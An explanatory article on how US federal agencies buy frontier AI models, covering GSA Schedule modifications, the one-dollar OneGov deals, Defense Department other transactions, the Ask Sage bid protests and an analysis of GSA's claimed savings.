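# How the US government buys frontier AI: contract routes, one-dollar prices and government-wide deals

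## How federal purchasing works and where AI models entered it

The US federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services. It spends nearly $1 trillion a year on procurement, according to the White House's *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (2025). Most of this spending is governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Since 2025 agencies have also been buying frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Civilian agencies mostly order them from a catalogue kept by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has relied on other transactions (OTs). These are binding agreements that are not procurement contracts, so most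 procurement statutes and the FAR do not apply to them.

Both routes are shortcuts, and it is hard to see what they cut without knowing the long way round.

### An ordinary purchase, step by step

Suppose an office in a civilian agency wants software to draft and summarize documents. Its staff first describe the need and research the market. The current rules are in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the FAR by the four officials who jointly issue it. Market research is required before an agency solicits offers or places an order above the "simplified acquisition threshold", now $350,000. Staff then look for a commercial product on an existing governmentwide contract. If none fits, they consider whether they could change the requirement so that one does. Their next preference is a commercial product sold elsewhere, and their last is custom work.

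Congress wrote the preference for commercial products into law in 1994 so that taxpayers would not fund the development of something already on the market. The White House's *Ensuring Commercial, Cost-Effective Solutions in Federal Contracts* (2025) strengthened the preference by requiring a contracting officer who wants a non-commercial product to send the reasons, market research and price analysis to the agency's senior procurement executive, who approves or refuses in writing. A model built to an agency's own specification would probably need this approval, while a ChatGPT subscription does not.

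Budget staff next confirm that the funds exist, which protects Congress's control over spending. The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated and, outside emergencies, from accepting voluntary services.

Only a contracting officer can sign the contract. This official has a written certificate of appointment that states the limits of their authority. Under Part 1 of the rewrite, the officer must confirm before signing that the purchase meets every legal requirement and that funds are available. The officer must also treat competing companies impartially. Specialists in law, audit or information security can advise, but even a chief information officer cannot commit the agency to buying a particular chatbot. Such a promise does not bind the government unless an official with the right authority later ratifies it. The main exception is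 that agencies may let the employees who will use a product make "micro-purchases", currently up to $15,000.

The contracting officer's largest duty is to compete the purchase. The default is full and open competition, in which any responsible seller may make an offer. Part 6, as the FAR Council has rewritten it, has exceptions, for instance when only one company can meet the need or when delay would seriously injure the government. Poor planning is never an excuse. A contract given to one company without competition is a sole-source award, and it normally needs a written justification. Who must approve it depends on the value:

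- up to $900,000, the contracting officer alone
- up to $20 million, the agency's advocate for competition
- up to $90 million ($150 million at the Defense Department), the head of the procuring activity
- above that, the senior procurement executive

The agency must usually publish the justification within 14 days of the award. These rules protect taxpayers from prices set without competition and rival companies from favoritism. But purchases under GSA's catalogue procedures count as competitive by definition, and Part 6 does not apply to modifications within the scope of an existing contract. These gaps matter for AI because most of the AI offers of 2025 were made as modifications to catalogue contracts.

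The officer then has to find the price fair and reasonable, typically by comparing quotes with one another and with what commercial customers pay. Because this check guards against overpaying, a one-dollar offer passes easily, but the officer doesn't learn from it what the price will be in the second year.

The agency awards the contract to the company whose offer is the best value, which need not be the cheapest. A losing company can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the decision, usually before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also audits for Congress. Protests are slow and annoying for agencies, but they give someone outside the agency a reason to check its work.

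After signing a contract, an agency still needs security approval before it can use the product. FedRAMP is the federal program that authorizes the security of cloud services for government use. An authority to operate is a senior agency official's written decision to accept the risk of running a particular system. GSA's buyer's guide, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current label for AI), limits agencies to cloud providers that have FedRAMP authorization or are in the process of getting it, so an agency can place an order while the security review is still under way. GSA also encourages agencies to build on an authority to operate that another agency has already granted, which saves money but makes them rely heavily on the first agency's review.

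Testing is the least binding step in buying ordinary software. GSA recommends a sandbox or a pilot with a small group of users before any large purchase, but only as best practice, with no penalty for skipping it. Major weapon programs must undergo much stricter operational testing, in which representative users try the system in realistic conditions, overseen by an office independent of the buyer.

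Finally, the agency pays by invoice or government purchase card. A contracting officer's representative, usually someone who understands the product, monitors whether the company delivers but cannot change the price or quantity.

### Vehicles, orders and three kinds of price

Agencies usually buy through a procurement vehicle, a standing contract or legal authority that lets them place orders without repeating the full sequence each time. The White House's *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (2025) defines the common type as an agreement for ordering over a set period without fixing quantities or delivery dates in advance. The vehicle sets who may sell what and on which terms, but an agency commits money only when it places an order.

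When GSA announces a deal with an AI company, it has usually created or changed a contract vehicle. Readers can't infer from the deal alone how many agencies have placed orders or whether their staff use the product.

The most important contract vehicle for AI is GSA's Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products and services. Agencies buy more than $70 billion a year through the Schedule program, which includes a branch at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *A Revolutionary Overhaul of the FSS Ordering Procedures* (2025). The White House's procurement policy office labels some governmentwide contracts "required use." Under Part 8 of the FAR Council's rewrite, an agency must use such a contract if the contract meets its need, unless the head of the agency's contracting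 activity grants an exception.

How much competition a Schedule order requires depends on its size. Under GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, an official spending $15,000 or less may pick any contractor that can meet the need. For orders above $15,000 and up to $350,000, the official need only look through three contractors' catalogues if the product is clearly defined and the price is fixed. Above $350,000, unless the agency can justify a sole-source order, it must either post a request for quotes on GSA's online system or send it to enough contractors that three will probably answer. The agency never has to judge whether a catalogue price is fair, because GSA did that when it set up the underlying contract. An agency that insists on one maker's brand must record why competing products would not meet its need.

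A one-dollar order falls at the bottom of this scale, even if it covers a whole department, so the agency does not have to ask any rival for a quote. At a metered price, the same product could easily cost a large department more than $350,000 a year, and the agency would then have to seek competing quotes or justify not doing so. The low price therefore removes most of the competition just as staff are forming their habits.

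AI companies charge the government in three ways. Under per-user pricing, an agency pays for each employee who has an account. Under per-agency pricing, it pays one sum for everybody, so a department of 100,000 people pays the same as a commission of 50. Under per-token pricing, it pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Paying for measured use in this way is called consumption pricing.

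A discount on tokens lowers the price per token but doesn't cap the total bill. An agency that gets a 50 percent discount and triples its use pays 50 percent more than its original use would have cost at full price. GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and advises them to set limits and review consumption reports.

### How AI models came in, 2025 to 2026

The administration was rewriting the purchasing rules in the same months in which the AI companies arrived with their offers.

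- **March 20, 2025.** President Trump orders agencies to propose handing GSA their purchasing of common goods and services, a category worth about $490 billion a year. The same White House order tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind executive agencies, to put GSA's head in charge of governmentwide contracts for information technology.
- **April 15, 2025.** Trump signs the order on commercial buying and a second one on the FAR, which had passed 2,000 pages. The White House wants to keep only what statute requires or sound procurement needs.
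- **April 29, 2025.** GSA launches OneGov, its program for negotiating one set of prices and terms with a technology company for the whole government.
- **July 14, 2025.** The CDAO (2025), the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announces awards to frontier AI companies. MeriTalk names them as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may pay, so the combined $800 million is not money spent.
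- **August 6, 2025.** GSA and OpenAI offer ChatGPT Enterprise through the Schedule at $1 per agency for one year. Anthropic and Google follow within the month with nominal-price offers of their own.
- **October 1, 2025.** The micro-purchase threshold rises from $10,000 to $15,000, under a rule in the Federal Register (2025). The simplified acquisition threshold goes from $250,000 to $350,000, as the Department of Energy (2025) told its contracting staff.
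- **June 23 and September 18, 2026.** The FAR Council publishes the first two sets of formal proposed rules for the new FAR.
- **Autumn 2026.** Metered prices replace the first one-dollar deals. By November 25, GSA lists Claude Enterprise at 40 percent off tokens until January 2029 and ChatGPT Enterprise at 50 percent off until December 2028. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge 47, 42 and 25 cents per agency, on offers that run out in February or March 2027.

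Agencies historically bought software through resellers, which hold the government contract and sell the maker's product through it. OneGov's stated aim was for GSA to deal directly with the companies that make the technology. GSA may now negotiate with them directly, but agencies still mostly order through resellers. As of November 2026, GSA's list sends buyers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to a reseller.

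The new FAR is not yet final law. Agencies adopted the rewritten text through "class deviations", which are formal permissions to depart from the regulation across many contracts. Many agencies have already issued contracts on the new terms, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a running account by the law firm Wiley. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that some of the proposed rules go further than the deviations did, and that a last set is still to come. Details such as the approval levels above could therefore change again.

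The Schedule's ordering rules shrank from about 9,500 words to about 2,400, by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's count, and moved out of the FAR into GSA's own regulation. The Coalition, an industry group, welcomes this because GSA can now update the rules faster, and it expects more competition as a result. That may happen, but GSA now writes the ordering rules for a catalogue that it also runs and through which it negotiates the AI deals. The remaining outside checks are public rulemaking and coordination with the White House's procurement office. There will also be fewer written records to check afterwards. OMB (2026) cites as an example of progress the replacement of five pages of rules on written acquisition plans with a one-page tip sheet and permission to plan orally where appropriate.

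### The two main routes against the ordinary sequence

The Defense Department's AI awards are other transaction agreements for prototypes, which are trial versions or uses of a technology. An agreements officer signs them instead of a contracting officer, and the government and the company negotiate most of the terms that the Federal Acquisition Regulation would otherwise set. Appropriations law still applies in full.

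| Step | Schedule order | Prototype OT |
|---|---|---|
| Need and market research | Kept, to the extent necessary | FAR rules do not apply; the department describes a problem and invites solutions |
| Available funds | Kept | Kept |
| Competition | Any seller up to $15,000; a look at three or more up to $350,000; wider requests for quotes above that | Required "to the maximum extent practicable", outside the FAR's procedures |
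| Price check | Skipped at the order, because GSA approved the catalogue price | No FAR price analysis; the agreements officer negotiates and judges the price |
| Signature | Contracting officer, or an authorized employee for a micro-purchase | Agreements officer |
| Security approval | Kept: FedRAMP, finished or in process, and an authority to operate | Kept, under the department's own security rules |
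| Testing before wide use | Recommended only | The prototype is the trial; independent operational testing is not automatic |
| Bid protest | Available at GAO | Narrow: GAO reviews only whether the department could properly use an OT |
| Payment | Invoice or purchase card | On the schedule in the agreement |

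## How a company's offer becomes an order through the GSA Schedule

Agencies bought ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar through a contract held by Carahsoft, one of the largest resellers of technology to the government, rather than by OpenAI. GSA announced the offer as a partnership with OpenAI and named no reseller. Carahsoft sells the products of more than 300 companies under the same contract. These details come from GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision on a rival company's protest, which also describes how GSA put the offer together.

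### From a reseller's contract to an agency's order

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, told GSA that a reseller typically gets a standard price from the maker, adds a markup and sells the product to the government. The reseller also handles ordering and invoicing. To list an IT product it does not make, it needs a letter of supply, in which the supplier commits to providing the product, according to Winvale's *GSA’s New Letter of Supply Requirements*.

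GSA added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's Schedule contract in June 2024, well before OneGov existed, through modification PS-0710. Agencies paid $191 per user per year before the one-dollar deal, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The day before that deal, GSA announced that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had joined the Schedule, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025), although ChatGPT had by then been on Carahsoft's contract for more than a year.

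GSA negotiated the new price with OpenAI, even though Carahsoft held the contract. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) later described the process for such offers. A company sends in an overview of itself, a list of what it already sells to the government, its proposed prices and a spreadsheet of product codes. GSA then checks whether the product is in broad use, and whether the discount is open to every agency and at least matches every discount now on offer. GSA wants offers to run until September 30, 2027 or later, and prefers to deal with the maker rather than a reseller. Its first priority is companies with over $500 million in annual federal sales, customers in all 24 of the largest agencies and a range of FedRAMP-authorized cloud products.

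OpenAI's 2025 offer would have done badly on several of these criteria because it lasted about a year, went through a reseller and came from a newcomer without FedRAMP authorization. So the published criteria do little to explain how the AI companies got their deals.

The reseller then has to change its contract, starting the process itself in an online system called eMod. Under the standard clause, GSA's *Modifications (Federal Supply Schedules)* (2022), GSA's contracting officer must approve any added product. The reseller must also notify the officer of a price reduction, but can submit it without prior approval. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) Modification Guide* (2025) has separate instructions for permanent and temporary reductions.

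Modification PS-1153 introduced ChatGPT's one-dollar price by revising Carahsoft's price list. Claude went through the same process faster. According to another GAO decision titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), on the Anthropic deal, GSA added Claude to Carahsoft's contract in July 2025 (PS-1133) and added the one-dollar price in a later modification (PS-1178). GSA announced that price on August 12.

Legally, then, the deal GSA called a landmark agreement was a new entry in an existing price list. An unnamed reseller executive likewise describes a OneGov deal as "like any other line item" on the Schedule in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

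Agencies saw a product code, CHATGPTENTBASE-FED, and a purchase guide from Carahsoft. Every subscription ended on September 30, 2026, regardless of when it began, so an agency that ordered on the first day, August 14, 2025, got thirteen and a half months, while one that ordered in mid-June 2026 got three and a half. Subscriptions did not renew automatically, and Carahsoft did not bill agencies later for extra users.

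The guide also lists paid extras, so an agency that placed a one-dollar order could spend much more in total. The extras are credits for the advanced models after the first 60 days, training and support priced by the number of users, and consulting packages from Slalom and BCG lasting up to a year.

Then the agency orders. The Department of Health and Human Services was the first to take up OpenAI's offer, through Carahsoft. GSA's answer to whether agencies must still hold a competition is yes. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the program's public page, tells buyers that the deals "are not exempt" from the ordinary ordering procedures. (The page still cites the FAR for these, although GSA's own manual took over the detailed steps on November 3, 2025, as the National Law Review reported.)

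But for a one-dollar order the rules require almost no competition, and GSA even allows an official to place the order orally. A larger order under the same Carahsoft contract drew four bids. GSA's communications office placed it in May 2026 for email distribution support worth up to $6.1 million over five years, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal awards.

An agency that wants to keep ChatGPT at more than a token price has to justify choosing that brand. It can't show that it considered alternatives by collecting quotes from three ChatGPT resellers, because the rules treat a brand-name product as peculiar to one manufacturer however many contractors sell it. Above $350,000, an agency may skip competition when a purchase is a logical follow-on to an earlier Schedule order, but only if it opened that earlier order to competition. An agency that simply picked ChatGPT for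 a dollar probably can't use that exception to stay with it.

The agency must also approve the product's security before using it. When the offer began, OpenAI was not on FedRAMP's list of authorized services, though it had said in January 2025 that it was working toward authorization. Each agency had to decide whether to wait for that authorization. FedScoop reported that ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini for Government and Perplexity received FedRAMP's Low authorization, its least demanding level, only around early 2026. By then, roughly half of OpenAI's offer period had passed.

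### What the modification avoided

If GSA had instead set up a new contract for a governmentwide chatbot, it would have had to publish its requirements, invite offers, compare OpenAI's with its rivals' and defend its choice against protests. Or it could have written a sole-source justification explaining why only OpenAI could meet its needs, but that would have been hard to argue because Claude and Gemini were on the same catalogue.

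A modification requires none of this as long as it stays within the scope of the original contract. GAO reasons that work outside the scope is in effect a new purchase, so the competition statutes apply to it. But Carahsoft's contract covers information technology products and services, and it is hard to think of software that would fall outside that scope.

OpenAI's one-dollar deal left the catalogue open to other companies. GSA publicly invited other American AI companies to follow OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google did so within weeks.

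### Who bargains and who enforces

GSA has found that agencies often pay different prices for identical software. It argues that the government, which spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, should bargain as a single buyer with one set of terms. This also spares agencies from repeating the same negotiation, which is why Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, called using OneGov a "no-brainer." The Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace under a five-year, $89 million contract that executives at Google and Carahsoft credit to the OneGov discount. The department's first users moved over in about 22 days.

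The argument is strongest for products like Workspace, which many agencies were already buying on different terms, and weaker for frontier AI in 2025, because agencies had few existing purchases to consolidate. GSA also doesn't guarantee volume. OpenAI's newer agreement, which GSA announced in September 2026, has no minimum order and no spending commitment. GSA offers companies easy access to federal customers, and the size of the federal budget matters only to the extent that agencies later choose to buy.

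Mike Horton, the Department of Transportation's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, objects that central deals separate the people who use a product from the people who can enforce the contract. Agencies want different things from the same software, he told FedScoop, so each needs its own statement of work. He also wants the agency to hold "the hammer", meaning the power to make the company meet those terms. He expects confusion over who is accountable if GSA's contracting officers sit between the agency and the company. An AI leader still in government, who spoke anonymously, complained about GSA's customer service and predicted that agencies with a problem would be leaving voicemails for someone outside their chain of command.

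Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology buyer, said GSA settles prices and terms and "does not see itself as a middle-man" for daily support. Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's government sales, said agencies go directly to the company for help.

The ordering rules partly support GSA. An agency's own contracting officer normally issues the final decision in a dispute over an order, and must consult GSA's contracting officer first only if the dispute depends on important terms of the Schedule contract or raises a significant issue in running it. The agency can also describe its own requirements when it asks for quotes. So Horton is wrong if he means that the agency loses its formal authority.

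An agency's usual leverage is the money it can withhold, and an agency that has paid one dollar has little to withhold. Its contract is also with Carahsoft, while the engineers who could fix a problem work at OpenAI. This arrangement works while everyone cooperates, but it would be harder to use against a maker that changed its product in a way the agency disliked.

### What happened to the resellers

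OneGov was supposed to shrink the reseller's role. In June 2025, GSA wrote to ten resellers asking for a breakdown of the makers' costs, their own markups and any other fees, and was considering a cap on markups, according to Washington Technology's *GSA expands contract reviews to resellers* (2025). In early 2026, GSA asked the wider industry how resellers add value, having already found "significant variance" in their services and markups, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Industry Input On Value Added By IT Resellers*.

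GSA's complaint about markups that no one can explain is fair, but it also found that resellers do work the makers are not set up to do. Hale said in June 2025 that he wanted to "flip" the relationship between makers and resellers. By December he was telling FedScoop that makers "don't have the capabilities" to fill the resellers' roles, and that getting a large maker onto the Schedule takes time. GSA now calls the early reseller deals an intentional transition.

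In November 2025, Perplexity became the first AI platform to sign a direct deal with GSA and sell on the Schedule without a reseller. Under OpenAI's September 2026 agreement, agencies can order directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces.

By August 2026 GSA planned to set baseline product prices with the makers and leave nearly everything else to resellers, according to Washington Technology's *GSA's agenda for resellers focuses on service pricing transparency* (2026). A GSA official quoted by FedScoop said that some resellers might become subcontractors to the makers. Resellers will probably earn less from licenses and more from services such as integration and training. The one-dollar offers were already a sign of this shift, because a markup on one dollar earns a reseller almost nothing.

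### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage is a small Virginia company that sells generative AI to organizations. Carahsoft has sold Ask Sage's products since September 2024, under the same contract it uses to sell ChatGPT and Claude. When GSA announced the one-dollar deals, Ask Sage emailed to ask how they worked, and GSA explained that the deals were offers under Carahsoft's contract. On August 15, 2025, Ask Sage protested both deals at GAO.

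Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, formerly the Air Force's chief software officer, set out the claims in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*:

- **Price.** The FAR requires commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. Unlimited use for a dollar a year matches no commercial practice.
- **Competition.** GSA got around the competition rules, and the deals would frustrate full and open competition later.
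- **Security.** ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal authorization. Neither company's product met the export-control rules for defense technology or the rules for sensitive but unclassified information.
- **Lock-in.** The deals covered one year, with no clear price for the years after it.
- **OneGov itself.** GSA had promised to deal directly with makers and then used a large reseller.

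Chaillan also accused GSA of misleading agencies because, by his account, the one-dollar price covered only the commercial interface and agencies would pay regular fees for secure models. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sold AI from the same catalogue at ordinary prices. Some of its claims now look weaker. Chaillan said the products could not "be used in any meaningful way", but a cabinet department took up the offer and ChatGPT Enterprise later got a FedRAMP authorization. His question about the price in later years was a good one, and GSA had no public answer to it in August 2025.

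GAO dismissed both protests on December 18, 2025, without ruling on any of these claims. It gave the same two-part reasoning, in nearly identical words, in both decisions (B-423826 for OpenAI and B-423827 for Anthropic).

The main ground is contract administration. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows GAO to review solicitations and the award or proposed award of contracts, but GAO generally treats changes to a contract after award as a matter between the agency and the contractor. Ask Sage's protests fell outside GAO's jurisdiction because the company conceded that it wanted to undo a modification and had asked for the one-dollar parts of Carahsoft's contract to be terminated immediately.

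There is an exception for modifications that go beyond the original contract's scope, but Ask Sage invoked it only after GSA had asked for dismissal. It argued that the one-dollar deals were a "material" expansion of Carahsoft's contract. GAO did not decide whether they were, because it held that Ask Sage could not raise the question. Only an "interested party" may protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. Ask Sage, a supplier to Carahsoft, replied that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic in a shared sales channel. GAO accepted in a footnote that the deals might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but said that this kind of supplier interest is not direct enough.

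GAO dismissed the protests as matters of contract administration, the sole ground given in its own summary. In the decisions, standing matters only to the exception for out-of-scope modifications. A protester with better standing that brought the same complaints about price, security and lock-in would therefore still lose, unless it could also argue that the modification was out of scope. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* mentions both grounds but puts standing first, which can give the impression that standing decided the case.

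Ask Sage filed a third protest, on the same basic grounds, after GSA announced its 47-cent deal for Google's Gemini on August 21. Chaillan confirmed the filing the next day, before it appeared on GAO's docket, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*. The outcome is unclear, because the December decisions cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Washington Technology's report on them does not mention a Google ruling. Google's offer also involved Carahsoft, so if GAO did rule on the protest, it probably rejected it for the same reason.

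GAO dismissed the protests without deciding whether a one-dollar price is lawful, whether the products were secure enough to offer or whether the modifications were within scope. A company able to bid for a Schedule contract itself would have a better chance of getting GAO to consider the scope question. But protesters generally have only ten days to file after learning the grounds for a protest, so it is too late to challenge the 2025 modifications there. The Court of Federal Claims also hears protests and is not bound by GAO's dismissals, but a company that is only a supplier would have trouble establishing standing there too.

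Protests against agency orders are more promising. A company with its own Schedule contract, such as Perplexity, can protest if an agency wrongly excludes it from a competition for an order or treats its quote unfairly. This was hardly worth doing while an order cost a dollar and the agency could choose any company it liked. Metered prices bring large orders back under the competition rules, so a rival can protest if an agency breaks them.

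## The offers of 2025 and 2026 and the savings claimed for them

Between August and November 2025, GSA announced AI arrangements with eight American companies. It publishes the terms of most of them in a running list, which it revised several times in 2026 as offers came up for renewal.

| Company and product | Price and unit | Who may order | Start and end | What it includes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
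| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Federal executive branch | August 2025 to September 30, 2026 | Core product, training, 60 days of unlimited advanced features | No automatic renewal; 50% off tokens from October 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 per agency | All three federal branches | August 2025 to October 31, 2026, after two extensions | Haiku and Sonnet models, technical support | 40% off tokens, announced October 27, 2026 |
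| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | August 2025 to February 28, 2027, after two extensions | Gemini and Google's AI platform, plus 20% off Google's own cloud services | No successor announced |
| xAI: Grok for Government | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | Federal agencies | September 2025 to March 14, 2027 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Mini, help from xAI's engineers | No successor announced |
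| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | Federal agencies | November 2025 to March 31, 2027 | Research and drafting tool that runs several companies' models | No successor announced |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Free for the first year | Federal agencies | From September 2025; end dates vary by product | Discounts on Microsoft 365 and on the Azure cloud | Multi-year discount on Copilot bundled with Microsoft 365 |
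| Amazon: AWS cloud and AI services | Up to $1 billion in credits, shared among agencies | Federal civilian agencies | August 2025 to December 31, 2028 | Credits for moving systems to AWS, training | No successor announced |
| Meta: Llama | Free to download | Anyone who accepts Meta's license | From September 2025; no end date | The model itself; the agency supplies the computers | Nothing to renew |

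An agency that took all five chatbots (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity) would have paid $3.14.

Microsoft's and Amazon's offers instead mostly reward agencies for spending money. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and Amazon's credits only reduce Amazon bills. Meta doesn't appear on GSA's price lists because there was no price to negotiate.

The one-dollar deals also included less than the announcements suggested. GSA's release on the Anthropic deal promised agencies the company's "frontier models with continuous updates". Carahsoft's purchase guide repeats the promise but limits access to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only", which excludes Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) offered unlimited use of advanced features such as Deep Research for only 60 days.

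### One dollar per agency or one dollar per user

News reports are inconsistent about whether Anthropic's $1 price was per agency or per user, and so are GSA's own pages. The August 2025 release offered "Access for $1 Per Agency". But GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a data feed from May, lists "$1 per User", and GSA's web list had the same label in August. Reporters then repeated the per-user label, as Robles (2026) did in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*.

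The price was almost certainly one dollar per agency. *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the buyers' guide from Carahsoft, which held the contract and took the orders, lists a "Price per organization". Carahsoft kept that wording when it reissued the guide with a later end date, so the unit doesn't seem to have changed at the first extension. GSA's list is a weaker source. In May it showed Gemini's offer ending on December 31, 2026, but by August it showed September 30, so either the end date was moved earlier or someone entered it wrongly. Some doubt remains about October 2026, the last month of the offer, because the guide covers only the period through the end of September.

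The pricing unit matters to a large buyer. At a dollar per user, a department with 100,000 users would have paid $100,000, well above the $15,000 limit for ordering without considering rival sellers.

### The second round

OpenAI was the first to move to metered prices. Its new agreement runs for 27 months, from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, and takes 50 percent off the price of token use across its ChatGPT models. GSA lists no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month, or $180 a year, which is close to the $191 that agencies paid before the one-dollar deal. An agency can therefore still give every employee an account for free, and it pays when they use it.

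Some of the more interesting terms are missing from GSA's press release. The news blog Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) found them in the summary on GSA's OneGov page:

- "most-favored pricing protections", which normally means that the seller may not give a comparable customer a better price
- a duty on OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and cost savings
- a checkpoint after one year to assess progress

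GSA has not published the wording of the price protection. Such clauses usually protect a buyer from paying more than other buyers, but they don't help much if the company raises its prices for everyone. Bot Mutiny also points out that neither the release nor the summary gives a price per token or identifies the list price the 50 percent discount applies to. An outsider therefore can't work out what an agency will pay.

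Anthropic's one-dollar offer was due to end on August 10, 2026, but was extended to September 30 and then to October 31. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that the October date appeared on GSA's website on September 17. GSA and Anthropic announced the offer's replacement on October 27, four days before it ran out.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announces a 40 percent discount, with no minimum spend, on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software call the model. The discount lasts until January 31, 2029, according to Constantin's *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (2026). It already applies to purchases from Anthropic, and Anthropic promises it "in the coming months" for agencies that get Claude through a cloud provider.

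Both deals are open to far more buyers than the one-dollar offers were. State, local and tribal governments can now order, as can all three branches of the federal government. OpenAI said its agreement could reach about 23 million people.

Google has kept its nominal price. GSA first extended the 47-cent offer to November 15, a date given by Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. That day was a Sunday, and GSA's website did not show a new end date, February 28, 2027, until the Tuesday after, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Agencies relying on the public list had two days in which the offer appeared to have lapsed. (What short notice of this kind does to an agency that depends on the product is a matter for the later section on renewal.)

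If agencies care mainly about price, they are likely to move toward Gemini, Grok and Perplexity over the winter, while those three still cost almost nothing. If most agencies stay with ChatGPT and Claude, that will be decent evidence that they value those products or that switching is hard.

### What GSA counts as savings

In September 2026 GSA put OneGov's savings since its launch at about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion came from AI agreements, which GSA credits with expanding access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The reported total rose quickly, from just over $1.6 billion in mid-August (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*) to more than $1.8 billion by late October (Constantin).

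GSA has not explained how it calculates these numbers or which agreements it classes as AI. But the published figures are enough for a rough check.

GSA's figure of $1.4 billion works out to $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. ChatGPT's old Schedule price was $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner. At that price, a year's subscription for all 3.5 million people would cost $669 million, less than half of GSA's figure. Covering the thirteen months between the first offers and GSA's announcement would cost about $724 million.

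At $191 each, GSA would need 7.3 million subscriptions to reach $1.4 billion, or about two for every employee. It may well be counting employees more than once, because many agencies have taken several of the offers. If GSA multiplies each product's normal price by the number of people who could use it, an employee with access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini counts three times. GSA may also be using prices higher than $191 or including Amazon's credits, in which case a figure per employee doesn't mean much.

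The 3.5 million figure is also odd, because the government has only roughly two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. GSA must be including military personnel or postal workers, or counting some people more than once. The Defense Department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to a headline in Nextgov, but it is unclear whether GSA includes those users.

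### Access, use and what agencies would have bought

Most of the published numbers measure access to chatbots rather than use. OpenAI told reporters that over 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements, but did not say how many had opened it. GSA has published no count of orders for any of the one-dollar deals, and Bot Mutiny found no count for OpenAI's new one.

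Anthropic comes closer to measuring use. It reports that weekly active users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February 2026, and that usage across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. It doesn't give the starting numbers, so these increases could describe ten thousand people or several hundred thousand. The company also counts about 500 federal, state and local organizations as users.

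The best figure for AI use at a single agency comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. More than 70 percent of its staff use large language models, and they can choose from four AI tools, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). The share is probably lower across the whole government, because OPM is small and staffed mostly by office workers, while other agencies also employ park rangers, nurses and border guards.

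Even counting active users wouldn't give the true saving, though. A discount saves money only on things the buyer would have bought anyway:

saving = (subscriptions agencies would have bought) × (price they would have paid) − (what they did pay)

With nominal prices the last term is close to zero, and $191 is a reasonable value for the price. The savings therefore depend almost entirely on how many subscriptions agencies would have bought without the deal, which nobody outside government knows. Agencies could already buy ChatGPT at that price before the one-dollar deal, so their earlier orders would be a good guide, but GSA's savings announcements don't include them. The last row below assumes one subscription for every ten employees.

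| What is counted | People | Saving over a year at $191 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone GSA credits with access | 3.5 million | $669 million |
| Active users, if every agency matched OPM's 70% | 2.45 million | $468 million |
| Government employees with access to ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count | 1 million | $191 million |
| Likely purchases, if agencies had bought for one employee in ten | 350,000 | $67 million |

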